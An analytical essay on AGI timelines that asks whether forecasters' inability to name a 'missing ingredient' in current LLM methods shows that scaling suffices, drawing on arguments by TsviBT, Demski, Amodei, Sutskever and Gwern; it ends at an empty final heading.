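# Unknown Missing Ingredients in AI: Is Failure to Name One Evidence That None Exists?

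## What it means for an ingredient to be missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including original research. Forecasters disagree about whether the methods behind today's large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and AI agents, could produce AGI with more computing power and engineering, or whether an ingredient is missing. A missing ingredient is an idea that AGI requires and these methods lack. Many people who believe there is one cannot say what it is. Some forecasters conclude that there is probably nothing to find, others that AGI needs ideas nobody can yet put into words, and others that something is missing but research will soon supply it.

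An exchange from July 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is typical. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), argued that making AGI takes a set of significant ideas about intelligence and that people probably still lack some of them. A reader, Adele Lopez, asked him to name one specific thing that LLMs would not be able to do soon, but that would lead him to expect AGI earlier if one did it within three years. He answered that they would not "understand stuff deeply", and added that he grasped the phenomenon he had in mind "at most pre-theoretically, certainly not explicitly".

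Lopez then offered TsviBT some tests, such as whether an LLM could solve a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful. TsviBT replied that this wouldn't count without more context, because a short script could print a long list of definitions and a few would probably turn out to be new and useful. He suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training text, then seeing whether the model could answer questions about it after a few examples. When another reader, Nick Tarleton, pressed him on this much later, TsviBT called his example "very underspecified/confused". Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone wrote down the cross product, the operation that now defines it, and he could no longer say whether the experimenter should remove the cross product too.

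People fail to name things for several reasons, so such an answer is not necessarily an admission that nothing is missing. TsviBT argues that people constantly rely on judgements they could not define precisely enough to bet on, as when a court infers intent. That is fair, but it leaves the other side with nothing to check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told TsviBT that he would persuade more people by stating what AIs would fail to do.

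Other people may know what is missing and decline to say. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the methods then in use were quite likely "not quite going to be the AGI form factor". Asked which idea would come next, he said it was hard to be specific. By November 2025 he had left to found the company Safe Superintelligence, and his answer to Patel had changed. He said that people learn far more robustly than models do, and that this points to some principle of machine learning. He had "a lot of opinions" about what the principle was, but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. An outsider cannot tell whether someone who withholds an answer in this way has a good idea.

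So one person's failure to name a missing ingredient is weak evidence that none exists. A whole field's failure could be stronger evidence. Many researchers have looked for what current methods lack, and nobody has shown that AGI needs any particular thing they have proposed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to have succeeded by now if something was missing.

### A target and a budget

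A missing ingredient is an idea or method that current AI lacks and that is necessary to build AGI at an affordable cost. Whether something qualifies therefore depends on what one is trying to build and how much one can spend.

Definitions of the target vary. Steve Newman, a software engineer, defines AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Sutskever prefers to describe a mind that can learn any job rather than one that already knows them all, which makes the ability to learn after release part of the target. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, sets a narrower target in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with TsviBT. He needs AI only to be good enough at programming and related work to greatly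 speed up AI research, after which the remaining gaps could close faster. The ability to invent new concepts might be unnecessary for Demski's target but necessary for AGI, which has to do original research.

The budget matters because intelligence already exists. TsviBT concedes in a parenthesis that AGI must be feasible somehow, "because evolution did it". One of his readers, Max H, argued from this that evolution sets an upper limit on the difficulty of the problem and on the size of the solution, which fits into about 1,000 cubic centimetres and runs on about 10 watts. Since mutation and selection got past every obstacle without foresight, he reasoned, there can be only so many hard ones. The limit is real but very loose, because evolution ran across a whole planet for an enormous stretch of time. A problem can fall well inside that limit and still be far beyond any research programme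 that people could pay for.

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that with enough computing power, engineers could eventually repeat the evolution of intelligence on computers. TsviBT broadly agrees, but he expects a first attempt to produce nothing of interest, because setting up a simulated world in which intelligence evolves is a hard conceptual problem, and shortcuts that reduce the computing power needed may also remove whatever allowed real evolution to succeed. The existence of human minds proves that intelligence is possible but does not supply a method for creating it, and the dispute over missing ingredients concerns methods that people could feasibly carry out.

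Some ideas matter only because they reduce the computation a task needs. Sutskever gives the example of a value function, a component that estimates partway through a task how well things are going. He says that anything a developer can do with one can also be done without one, "just more slowly". If "more slowly" means twice the computation, the value function is a convenience, but if it means a million times as much, the value function is a missing ingredient for forecasting purposes. Thane, a commenter on Newman's essay, takes the second view of LLMs in general. He thinks they solve problems by finding the closest template in a vast store and adjusting it, whereas people build a model of each problem. He compares this to filling an irregular shape with paper cut-outs instead of colouring it in with a pencil. Enough cut-outs can match the shape as closely as one likes, but he suspects that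 the resources required become prohibitive. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, asked him what in the design or training of LLMs keeps them from working the way people do. Thane was not sure, offered two guesses and said he would rather not go into specifics.) Tarleton leans the other way and sees no reason why a system that learns less efficiently than people could not make up the difference with a feasible amount of brute force.

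A blocker is any specific obstacle said to stop current methods from reaching AGI, and it can be a lack of computing power rather than a missing idea. For example, Sutskever mentions that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, engineers might understand everything about how people learn and still lack machines powerful enough to imitate it.

### The methods in question

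In pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, developers adjust a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its errors shrink predictably as developers add computation, data and parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). Scaling means improving AI by adding these while leaving the methods largely unchanged. Sutskever dates the "age of scaling" to roughly 2020 to 2025 and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

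The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one version, people's ratings train a second network to do the scoring. In another, which became prominent with the "reasoning models" of late 2024, the model reasons at length about problems with checkable answers, and training favours the chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Demski describes these stages as lifting a ceiling. Pretraining alone could at best match what people write in quantity. Human ratings raise the ceiling to what people can recognise as good, and checkable answers raise it further, at least for problems that have them.

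Continual learning means that a system learns from experience after it has been trained and released, and retains what it learns. A model whose parameters stay fixed does not get better at sales calls after making 500 of them, as a person would, unless it can consult notes or other text from the earlier calls.

Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Short tasks with clear answers are the easiest for developers both to test on and to train on, and TsviBT and Newman both suspect that this overlap partly explains impressive scores. A system that scores well may still lack an ingredient needed for longer and messier work. If a system scores poorly, more of the old method may be enough to fix it, without a new idea.

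### Naming a candidate and showing that it is necessary

People have named several candidates. A named candidate is something proposed as a missing ingredient, whether or not it proves necessary. TsviBT lists nine that he has heard from people who think AGI is one step away, including memory, self-play, continual learning, sparsity, and networks that modify their own parameters. Newman suspects that AGI within a few years would require breakthroughs in continual learning and in access to "knowledge in the world", meaning the notes, lists and documents that people rely on when they work. Sutskever's candidate is whatever lets people generalise so much better than models.

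Saying that a particular idea is necessary for AGI is a much stronger claim than saying that something is missing. Let *C* be the lowest cost of reaching AGI with a given set of methods, and *B* the available budget. Something is missing if *C* exceeds *B* for the methods people have now. A particular idea is necessary only if *C* exceeds *B* for every set of methods that leaves it out, including sets that contain ideas nobody has had yet. To establish necessity, a researcher has to rule out every affordable substitute. Building AGI with continual learning would not establish that continual learning is necessary. It would show that continual learning was part of a sufficient set of methods, but something else might have worked in its place.

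In the comments under Newman's essay, Greenblatt asked whether AI needs a new method of continual learning to do a week of a programmer's work. He estimated that the programmer would write under 20,000 lines of code, at about ten tokens each, and read not much more than that, so it would all fit into a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. He added that a company could keep training its models on records of their use inside the firm. He granted that models might use a long context less well than people use memory, and that such training might need too much data. Nobody in the thread could show that these substitutes would fail, so continual learning remained a plausible missing ingredient that had not been shown to be necessary.

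Current methods can lack something even if no particular idea is necessary. Suppose either of two new ideas would bring AGI within budget, but current methods alone would not. Neither idea is necessary, because the other would be enough. So the field could fail forever to prove any single candidate necessary, even if scaling alone would never reach AGI.

The same name can also cover very different amounts of understanding. TsviBT's example is self-play. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against copies of itself, so in one sense researchers have had self-play for years. But he thinks that children's play and the contests between organisms in evolution contain much richer ideas that happen to share the name. Someone who says "we just need self-play" may be naming either an existing method or a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

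Often a proposed missing ingredient is only a description of what systems fail to do. When Greenblatt pressed him, TsviBT eventually listed some tests, one of which was to match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data. That test describes a shortfall but not what would fix it. He also foresaw that someone could cheat by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, which would meet the test as worded without showing anything about learning from little data.

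### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a question people can state but cannot yet answer, such as how to make a model learn as quickly as a person does. An unknown unknown is a requirement that nobody has yet described. Nobody can give a current example of one, but there can still be evidence that some exist. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski reports an argument that Mateusz, an attendee at a live discussion, put to him. A critic names a shortcoming of LLMs, an optimist proposes a fix, the critic names another, and so on. After enough rounds, the optimist should generalise and expect shortcomings that nobody has described yet. Demski does not contest that expectation, but he disputes its importance. He replies that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, so an unforeseen requirement delays them but need not defeat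 them.

### Four separate claims

Much confusion comes from running these together:

- Nothing is missing, and scaling plus ordinary engineering will reach AGI.
- Something is missing, and researchers have already named it.
- Something is missing, and nobody can name it.
- Whatever is missing, researchers will find it soon.

The two middle claims can both be true, since current methods may lack both continual learning and something nobody has thought of. The last claim is about timing, and a person can accept it with or without a candidate in mind. The lack of proof that any particular ingredient is necessary gives some support to the view that nothing is missing, and it should lower anyone's confidence in a favourite candidate. But we would also expect to lack proof if the missing ingredient were hard to recognise. The lack of proof is little evidence about timing.

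Some people confuse the question of whether AI is missing an ingredient with the question of whether someone will find it soon. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), criticises those who argue that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He replies that even if it does need one, the new paradigm might arrive within a few years. TsviBT objects to the opposite mistake. Some people tell him that many teams are working on AGI, so if it needs a further idea, one of them will find it. He says this may be true, but it is a forecast about future discoveries, and using it to show that the field already has all the understanding it needs is "an accounting mistake".

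## The case that nothing is missing if nobody can say what it is

Some forecasters expect scaling and ordinary engineering to reach AGI, and some of them treat their critics' failure to name a missing ingredient as evidence for that. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he has held a version of this view for most of a decade. In February 2026 he explained it to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that his hypothesis was still the one he had set down in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". (He also recalled that OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out, which would make it 2018.)

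### The big blob of compute

Amodei's claim is that clever techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. He thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working however far developers scale it up
- two further factors, to do with normalisation and conditioning, that keep the calculations numerically stable

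The list does not include memory, planning or reasoning. If Amodei is right, nobody has to work out what intelligence consists of, because a big enough system will learn the components during training.

Predicting the next token is one objective that scales, and earning rewards in reinforcement learning is another. Patel pointed out that there were public scaling laws for how pretraining improved with computation, but none for reinforcement learning. Amodei answered that reinforcement learning was "actually just the same". Other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time added about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks.

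Amodei also expects reinforcement learning to broaden as pretraining did. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, largely fan fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. Developers started reinforcement learning on contest mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks, and he thinks generalisation will follow again.

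Outsiders can check only part of this, since the evidence for the wider range of tasks comes from Anthropic. Amodei gave a 90% chance of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He said his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was almost certain that AI would manage these too, because he already saw skills carrying over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

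The list is also broad. Demski describes the move to reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a pivot to a substantially new method, while Amodei sees it as another objective that scales, which the hypothesis already allowed for. If any successful new training method can count as part of the blob, the hypothesis is hard to refute, and we learn less from it about whether AGI needs another such method.

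### Why Amodei doubts that continual learning is necessary

Patel mainly objected that models do not learn on the job. He had spent years building tools for small text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he could not coach them over several months as he could an employee, so he still hired people. He also put to Amodei an objection he associated with Rich Sutton, the reinforcement learning researcher who wrote "The Bitter Lesson". According to this objection, developers would not need to build special training environments to teach a system to use Excel or a web browser if it had the core of human learning.

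Amodei granted that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words and people do not. But he guessed that this doesn't matter, because pretraining shouldn't be compared with a human lifetime. A model starts from random numbers, while a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so he placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. What a model learns from the text in front of it then falls between people's long-term and short-term learning. A million tokens of such text can take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that broad training together with this kind of learning "may just be enough", though he said he did not know for sure and that there might be gaps.

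Amodei's best example was programming, where he argued, much as Greenblatt had, that a model can read into its context window what a new employee takes six months to learn. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, and that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not one of the main complaints he heard. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. Patel's point seems stronger to me. Amodei's example shows that a written record can replace learning on the job where one exists, but a video editor's sense of what a client likes is mostly not written down. By Amodei's own estimate, coding models were then speeding up work by only 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

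He also argued that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, perhaps just by making context windows longer. That is a forecast about future research and does not bear on whether continual learning is necessary.

Patel then asked why, if researchers solve continual learning, they wouldn't go on to discover some other part of human intelligence that models lack. A couple of years earlier, hardly anyone had been talking about continual learning. People noticed its absence only when models had become expert in many fields and were still less useful than expected.

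Amodei replied that continual learning might not be a barrier, and that the history of machine learning is full of supposed barriers that "end up kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute". Critics used to say that models could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they could not reason, and then models became good at code and mathematics. He conceded that "some of them are real", and gave the need for data as an example. But critics had named every barrier he mentioned, while Patel was asking about barriers that nobody has named yet. The fall of named barriers is evidence about unnamed ones only if the two are similar.

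### The scaling hypothesis, 2020 to 2025

Amodei was describing from memory an idea that others had already argued for publicly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls the predictable link between scale and performance a scaling law. The independent writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), drew a much bolder conclusion from GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

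Gwern distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to find the right algorithms one by one, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, and scale helps them search.

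The strong version explains how a model could acquire abilities that nobody has identified. A model that guesses text at random needs 8 bits to correct each character. Once it has learned which letters are common, it needs about 5, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between the model and people consists of everything the model still fails to understand. For example, it may write that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or lose track of whether a character in a story is dead. Learning to avoid each kind of mistake improves prediction by a tiny amount (getting "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character), but training rewards even tiny improvements. He wrote, "If the ingredients are there, it's going to happen." On this account, it would hardly matter that people cannot list the ingredients of intelligence,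 because they would not have to find them themselves.

Gwern was frank about what could go wrong. The world might not contain enough text, the models might have to be impossibly large, or abstraction might need a different architecture altogether. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered these worries, but the scaling law itself could not. The fitted curve he used was

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

where *L* is the prediction error and *C* is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (one is about 10²⁰ operations). GPT-3 used about 3,640, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation gives 1.24, a reduction of 28%. When Gwern asked himself what new abilities that reduction would bring, his answer was "I don't know."

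In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic writing after GPT-3 accepted that larger models would be useful but predicted that they would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. Later models have contradicted this forecast, most obviously in mathematics and programming. Their progress does not quite vindicate the strong scaling hypothesis, however, because developers achieved it by adding reinforcement learning to larger models, and nobody can say how far larger models would have gone without it.

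Gwern's forecasts have a good but uneven record. In 2020 he asked whether people would soon be discussing a vastly larger system, trained on text, images and video, that could learn and plan across thousands of tasks such as coding. A note added in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." In May 2022, his *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that the scaling curves still had not bent, and predicted that continual learning would "just happen" once developers kept training their models on new data. According to a later note, scaling research still strongly supports this prediction, but nobody uses continual learning in practice yet. He also expected scale to fix image models' weakness to deliberately misleading pictures, but by 2025 that remained unproven because researchers had largely stopped working on the problem.

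One of the 2022 forecasts fits poorly with the idea that nothing new is needed. Gwern predicted at least one development that nobody would see coming, and mentioned that diffusion models, which came to dominate image generation, had appeared "out of nowhere" in 2020. So even a strong believer in scaling expected surprising new methods. He may have expected them to make AI cheaper or better rather than possible, but the two are not always easy to separate, because whether an ingredient counts as missing depends partly on the cost of reaching AGI.

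### Things that grow

Kokotajlo's more general reason to expect success by default, as TsviBT reports it, is that things that grow tend to succeed unless something blocks them. Farmers bred faster horses and fatter pigs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They bred from the animals they liked, and each generation included better ones to choose from. If training a neural network is like this, developers do not need to understand intelligence to produce it, and it is reasonable to ask a sceptic what will stop them.

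TsviBT agrees about the animals but thinks they had a hidden advantage. Evolution had already done an immense amount of search to produce the material that breeders work with, so almost any mixture of it yields a working animal. AI developers start from scratch, with circuits that an optimisation procedure has only just found. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were remixing and mutating detailed copies of human brains. He adds that bridges do not stay up merely because nothing prevents it. An engineer who sees no problem with a new gadget can reasonably assume it will work if she has built many similar ones, but nobody has built an AGI.

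I think the comparison with breeding is closer than TsviBT allows, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so start with the products of a great deal of thought. TsviBT doubts that this writing contains what a general intelligence needs, because even mathematicians publish their results and leave out most of the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them. If a model could work out from people's writing how they made their discoveries, the default that Kokotajlo describes would be fairly safe.

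### The demand for a specific gap

The same question about the burden of proof came up in an online discussion of short AI timelines. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, had proposed estimating when AI would greatly speed up AI research by starting from benchmark results and adjusting for the known gaps between benchmarks and real research. A critic objected that he had left out an important gap, the ability to come up with new concepts and paradigms. The critic argued that AI might make the engineering five times faster and still lack this ability for years.

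A forecaster from Lifland's organisation replied that they already had a list of gaps and that this was a rather weak addition. The forecaster was willing to include it but expected the line between old and new concepts to blur on inspection, and compared it to the old dispute over whether language models truly understand anything. The forecaster then asked whether the critic had a positive reason to think this gap would take years to cross even at five times the speed, or was just generally uncertain.

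A list of missing ingredients lets forecasters estimate how long each will take and check later whether they were right. An objection as loose as "new concepts" is hard to use that way. Defenders of short timelines also asked whether the ability to form concepts comes in degrees, and how anyone could measure progress in it. A critic answered that the trend they relied on was just as loose, since someone who ignored how search engines work might have concluded, when search engines first appeared, that computers had learned to write poetry. Each side thought the other had the burden of proof.

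Asking for a positive argument works less well against a requirement that nobody has described. Nobody can make such an argument for a particular unknown gap, so a forecaster who counts only gaps supported by arguments will allow no time for unknown ones.

### Would progress stop at human level?

Demski opened his debate with TsviBT by arguing from the trend in language models. He roughly estimated that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in June 2018, GPT-2 like a middle-school pupil in February 2019 and GPT-3 like a high-school student in June 2020. He put GPT-4 at undergraduate level in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at graduate level a year later, each in every subject at once. He said it would be "an odd coincidence" if progress stopped right around human level, since nothing about computer hardware makes that level special.

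TsviBT replied that the training data makes the human range special. People wrote most of the data, so a system that learns by imitating it could well stall somewhere in that range, and this would not be a coincidence. Demski accepted the point and said that it "invalidates Argument 1, at least as written".

Demski still expected progress to continue, partly because developers had already found ways to train models on something other than imitation. He also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. He took this as a sign that models can work out things nobody had told them. TsviBT thought it showed only that a model can attach a name to an idea it already has. On the question of how much data models need, Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers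 try to train models on about as much language as a person encounters. They had matched GPT-2 by changing the design somewhat and passing over the data repeatedly. TsviBT was unimpressed because GPT-2 was by then a very weak model.

Demski's original argument, if it had worked, would have supported the view that the current approach leads past human level by itself. After his concession, his case relies on developers changing their approach whenever they reach a limit, as they have done before. This gives little support to the claim that they already have everything they need.

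### The argument in premises

These people do not all make the same argument, but the case for inferring that nothing is missing from the fact that nobody can name it goes roughly like this:

1. Scaling current methods has kept improving AI across a widening range of tasks.
2. It will continue to do so until it produces AGI, unless current methods lack something that AGI requires.
3. If they lacked something, we would be able to say what.
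4. We cannot. Each candidate so far has turned out to be unnecessary, has a plausible substitute, or is too vague to test.
5. So current methods probably lack nothing.

The argument needs its third premise, because without it a sceptic can accept that AI keeps improving and that nobody has identified an obstacle, yet still think one exists. None of the people above defends this premise. TsviBT complains in the debate that those who expect AGI soon leave out a step in their reasoning. He offers several guesses at what it is, such as that AI will keep getting more creative or that it doesn't need to be creative at all. Forecasters come closest to this premise when they ask a critic to name the gap and carry on as before if the answer is poor.

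Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis doesn't need the third premise. According to the hypothesis, training will meet AGI's requirements even if nobody can state them. But someone who relies on it can't use the critics' silence as support, and has to show instead that training would meet those requirements at an affordable cost. The scaling curve gives the prediction error to expect for a given budget, but Gwern could not say which abilities a model would have at that level of error.

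## The case that ideas are missing that nobody can yet state

It is possible to think that AI lacks essential ideas without thinking that anyone should be able to name them. TsviBT holds this view. He thinks people should assume that ideas are missing until they see good evidence otherwise. He first made the case in 2023, and he gave a compact version in his 2025 debate with Demski:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
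2. A piece of silicon does not contain these ideas by default, so before looking at the evidence we should expect AGI to be a long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that people have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we should be fairly uninformed about when AGI will come, though somewhat inclined towards earlier dates.
5. An uninformed forecast spreads its probability over a long period.

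He claims, "though not super strongly", that people still lack some of the ideas AGI needs. He uses "idea" to mean something as important as gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors), search, or universal computation (the discovery that one machine can run any program).

TsviBT also thinks such ideas arrive slowly. Most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one in a lifetime, and many of the ideas have to come in sequence because each depends on the last. He is responding to Shulman, who argues that the computing power used for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, developers are now passing through the possible amounts quickly, so the chance of AGI in any given year is unusually high. TsviBT accepts this reasoning only if developers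 are scaling up every input that AGI needs. He counts original thinking about intelligence as an input, and he doesn't believe it has grown nearly as fast. Many of the field's new researchers are working on variations of the same few ideas.

### Why bridges stand

People often tell TsviBT that the old obstacles to AGI have gone and they can see no new ones, so AGI could arrive at any time. He replies by comparing AGI to a bridge, which stands because someone understood loads and steel well enough to arrange the parts so that they hold each other up. Someone who inspects a heap of beams and loose bolts and finds no particular flaw has learned almost nothing about whether it will carry a truck. TsviBT says he would change his mind if someone gave him a solid reason to think that current ideas deal with the central difficulty, or if someone had already built AGI.

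Demski thought this argument proved too much, because it also seems to show that bridges are always a long way off, yet people build them. Almost everything in the modern world looks very improbable to someone who starts from inert matter, so a forecaster has to start from the facts that intelligent people exist, that they are decades into a computing revolution, and that many of them are trying to build this particular thing. TsviBT replied that he meant a person standing beside the beams still has to understand a number of specific things before a bridge is possible, not that the beams would have to assemble themselves.

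Demski and TsviBT eventually agreed that their disagreement was about how adequate the existing ideas are. Demski imagined AI developers throwing beams into a river until the heap rises above the water and someone can drive across it. TsviBT thought the developers were more like people trying to build a bridge without an intuitive grasp of gravity.

The analogy is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a visible obstacle as a reason to expect success. It fits AI less well than civil engineering, because training can produce solutions that no engineer worked out. Nobody wrote down the rules that a language model uses to translate French, for example. TsviBT concedes that modern machine learning lets people build systems without understanding how they perform their tasks, but replies that these systems do extremely well on some kinds of task and can barely do others. Whether training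 can also produce solutions for the remaining kinds is an empirical question that the analogy can't settle.

TsviBT used another comparison to argue against extrapolating from trends. Someone who saw the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight might conclude that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but engineers had to invent several other technologies first. A trend can continue for a century even though each set of ideas behind it runs out. Demski agreed in general but doubted that this applied to AI, where he thinks the choice of method has mattered less than the effort people put into it. He claimed that genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning given similar ingenuity and computing power.

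### Does the evolution of the brain show that several ideas are needed?

When Demski asked where the big, hard, missing thing came from, TsviBT said, "Fundamentally it's priors." But he also has an argument from evolution. Natural selection acts on whole lives, so it can favour a small genetic change to brain development even if the benefit appears only after 20 years of growing up. AI developers, by contrast, get most of their feedback from tasks that a model finishes quickly, and they test their methods on small training runs because large ones cost too much to repeat often. So TsviBT expects them to find the ideas that help with short, clearly scored tasks and to miss many whose benefits take longer to appear. Demski agreed with all of this.

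It is a reason to think that AI research has blind spots, but we can't infer from it how many ideas researchers are missing. Evolution might have needed all the time it had to find only a few. One commenter argued that nearly all of the human mind's design was in place by the time chimpanzees appeared, and that the rest was a matter of scale, once our ancestors had the energy to run bigger brains and some use for them. TsviBT denied this and said he had no idea how anyone could know it. Even if the commenter is right, a chimpanzee's brain may rely on several ideas that AI researchers don't have.

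Another commenter argued that people acquire most of their abilities by learning during their lives, so evolution contributed less than it seems. But evolution produced the ability to learn, which could depend on one simple principle or on a dozen interacting ones. TsviBT's claim that AGI needs several ideas is plausible, but it does not follow from how brains evolved.

### Hints about what is missing

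TsviBT says something about what current models lack by distinguishing two ways of getting an idea. A person can copy it from someone else or originate it, which he calls getting it "originarily". Someone who independently reinvents an old idea also gets it originarily. TsviBT thinks children learn most things this way. A child works out largely alone what a chair is, then attaches the word "chair" to that concept. A language model, by contrast, learns from text written by people who already had the concept. He thinks whether AGI is near depends mainly on whether AI can gain ideas originarily.

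In 2023 he described the models' concepts as fixed and partial. A trained model can combine its concepts in new ways within some range, but it does not rework them to fit unfamiliar circumstances, so it would miss some analogies that a person would pick up easily. He did not think continual learning would fix this if it meant more training of the same kind. He also warned that fluent writing is misleading. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could predict the effect of changing them. He thinks we cannot infer this about a language model.

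Demski had seen something similar. He could discuss category theory with a model as if it were an interactive textbook and find no flaw in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. He had not tried this with reasoning models. He suspected the mistakes arose partly because developers train models to give an answer rather than admit uncertainty.

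According to TsviBT, "forming new concepts" is not a named candidate, though it sounds like one and readers tend to treat it that way. He told Demski that the two of them had not yet grasped even the basic thing they were trying to refer to, and that his descriptions were "just speculative hints". He added that he was not being coy, since he did not clearly know the answer either. He has in mind a collection of episodes, such as times when he thought hard about a problem or watched children cope with something radically unfamiliar. He wants his listeners to recall similar episodes of their own and ask what produced the useful results, how it got there, and whether a given computer program is likely to contain anything like it.

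So when he says "analogy", he is not specifying a component that a developer could add. One commenter proposed that software that generates three-dimensional scenes might be among the last few pieces of AGI, because people imagine scenes when they remember and plan. TsviBT replied that this kind of imagination in people probably comes from something more general, which building it in by hand would miss. His position is coherent. A doctor can be confident that a patient is ill, and describe the symptoms in detail, without being able to name the disease. But researchers cannot tell from a description of symptoms how many causes there are or how hard they will be to find.

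### How long the ideas might take

In 2023 TsviBT gave a 3 to 10% probability of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% in the 45 or so years after that. His median was about 2075. He thought AGI could also come much later, because it might be extremely hard, civilisation might collapse, or people might agree not to build it. He called these "butt-numbers" and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take, except that people didn't seem to have enough yet.

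In a later, undated comment, he wrote that he still basically thought everything in the essay. During the 2025 debate, he put the chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. In the comments afterwards, he gave his own probability of AGI by the end of 2030 as about 0.5 to 1%.

He also said how he would start to build a proper model. He would use a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of events to happen one after another. Suppose AGI needs *k* more ideas and researchers find them at an average rate of *λ* per year. The probability that they have found them all within *t* years is

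*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*λt*) × [1 + *λt* + (*λt*)²/2! + … + (*λt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find one such idea per decade on average. The chance of finding all the missing ideas within ten years is then 63% if one is missing, 26% if two are, 8% if three are and 0.4% if five are. A forecaster who considered every number from one to five equally likely would average the five cases and get about 20%.

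Uncertainty about how many ideas are missing spreads the probability of AGI over a long period, but it does not make AGI within a few years very unlikely. To put that probability as low as 1%, a forecaster has to be fairly confident that several ideas are missing or that such ideas come much less often than once a decade. TsviBT believes something like this, but it is a substantive belief about intelligence and research, and it is hard to reconcile with having almost no idea how much understanding is missing. The five-step argument supports a wide distribution better than it supports his.

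In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, last revised in 2007, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast databases of facts. Most researchers, he wrote, believed that it required new fundamental ideas, and therefore nobody could predict when it would happen. This is right if predicting means naming a date. But people who have to plan for AGI must treat some periods as more likely than others, and they can assign probabilities to those periods without claiming to know the date.

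### Is this just incredulity?

Demski gave several probabilities for AGI by about 2030 during the debate. The highest was 60%, and the last was 30%. TsviBT kept asking how he could be so confident and what he thought he saw. Demski complained that this was incredulity without specific content. He imagined Alice and Bob squinting at a distant object. Bob says it is a grain silo. Alice, who thinks it is a truck, asks him incredulously what he thinks he sees, though he has already told her. She would learn more by asking where the top of the silo is, or by pointing out the wheels.

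TsviBT answered that his confusion was about something specific, a step that he thinks people who expect AGI soon leave out of their reasoning. He could not have argued their side well enough to answer his own questions. This is a fair reply to someone who claims a 60% chance, because that person has to supply the step. But it doesn't support a figure as low as 1%, because failing to see why something should happen soon is not a reason to think it won't. TsviBT said he would disagree with someone who gave only a 10% chance by 2030, but would find it hard to know what to argue about.

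### What would count against it

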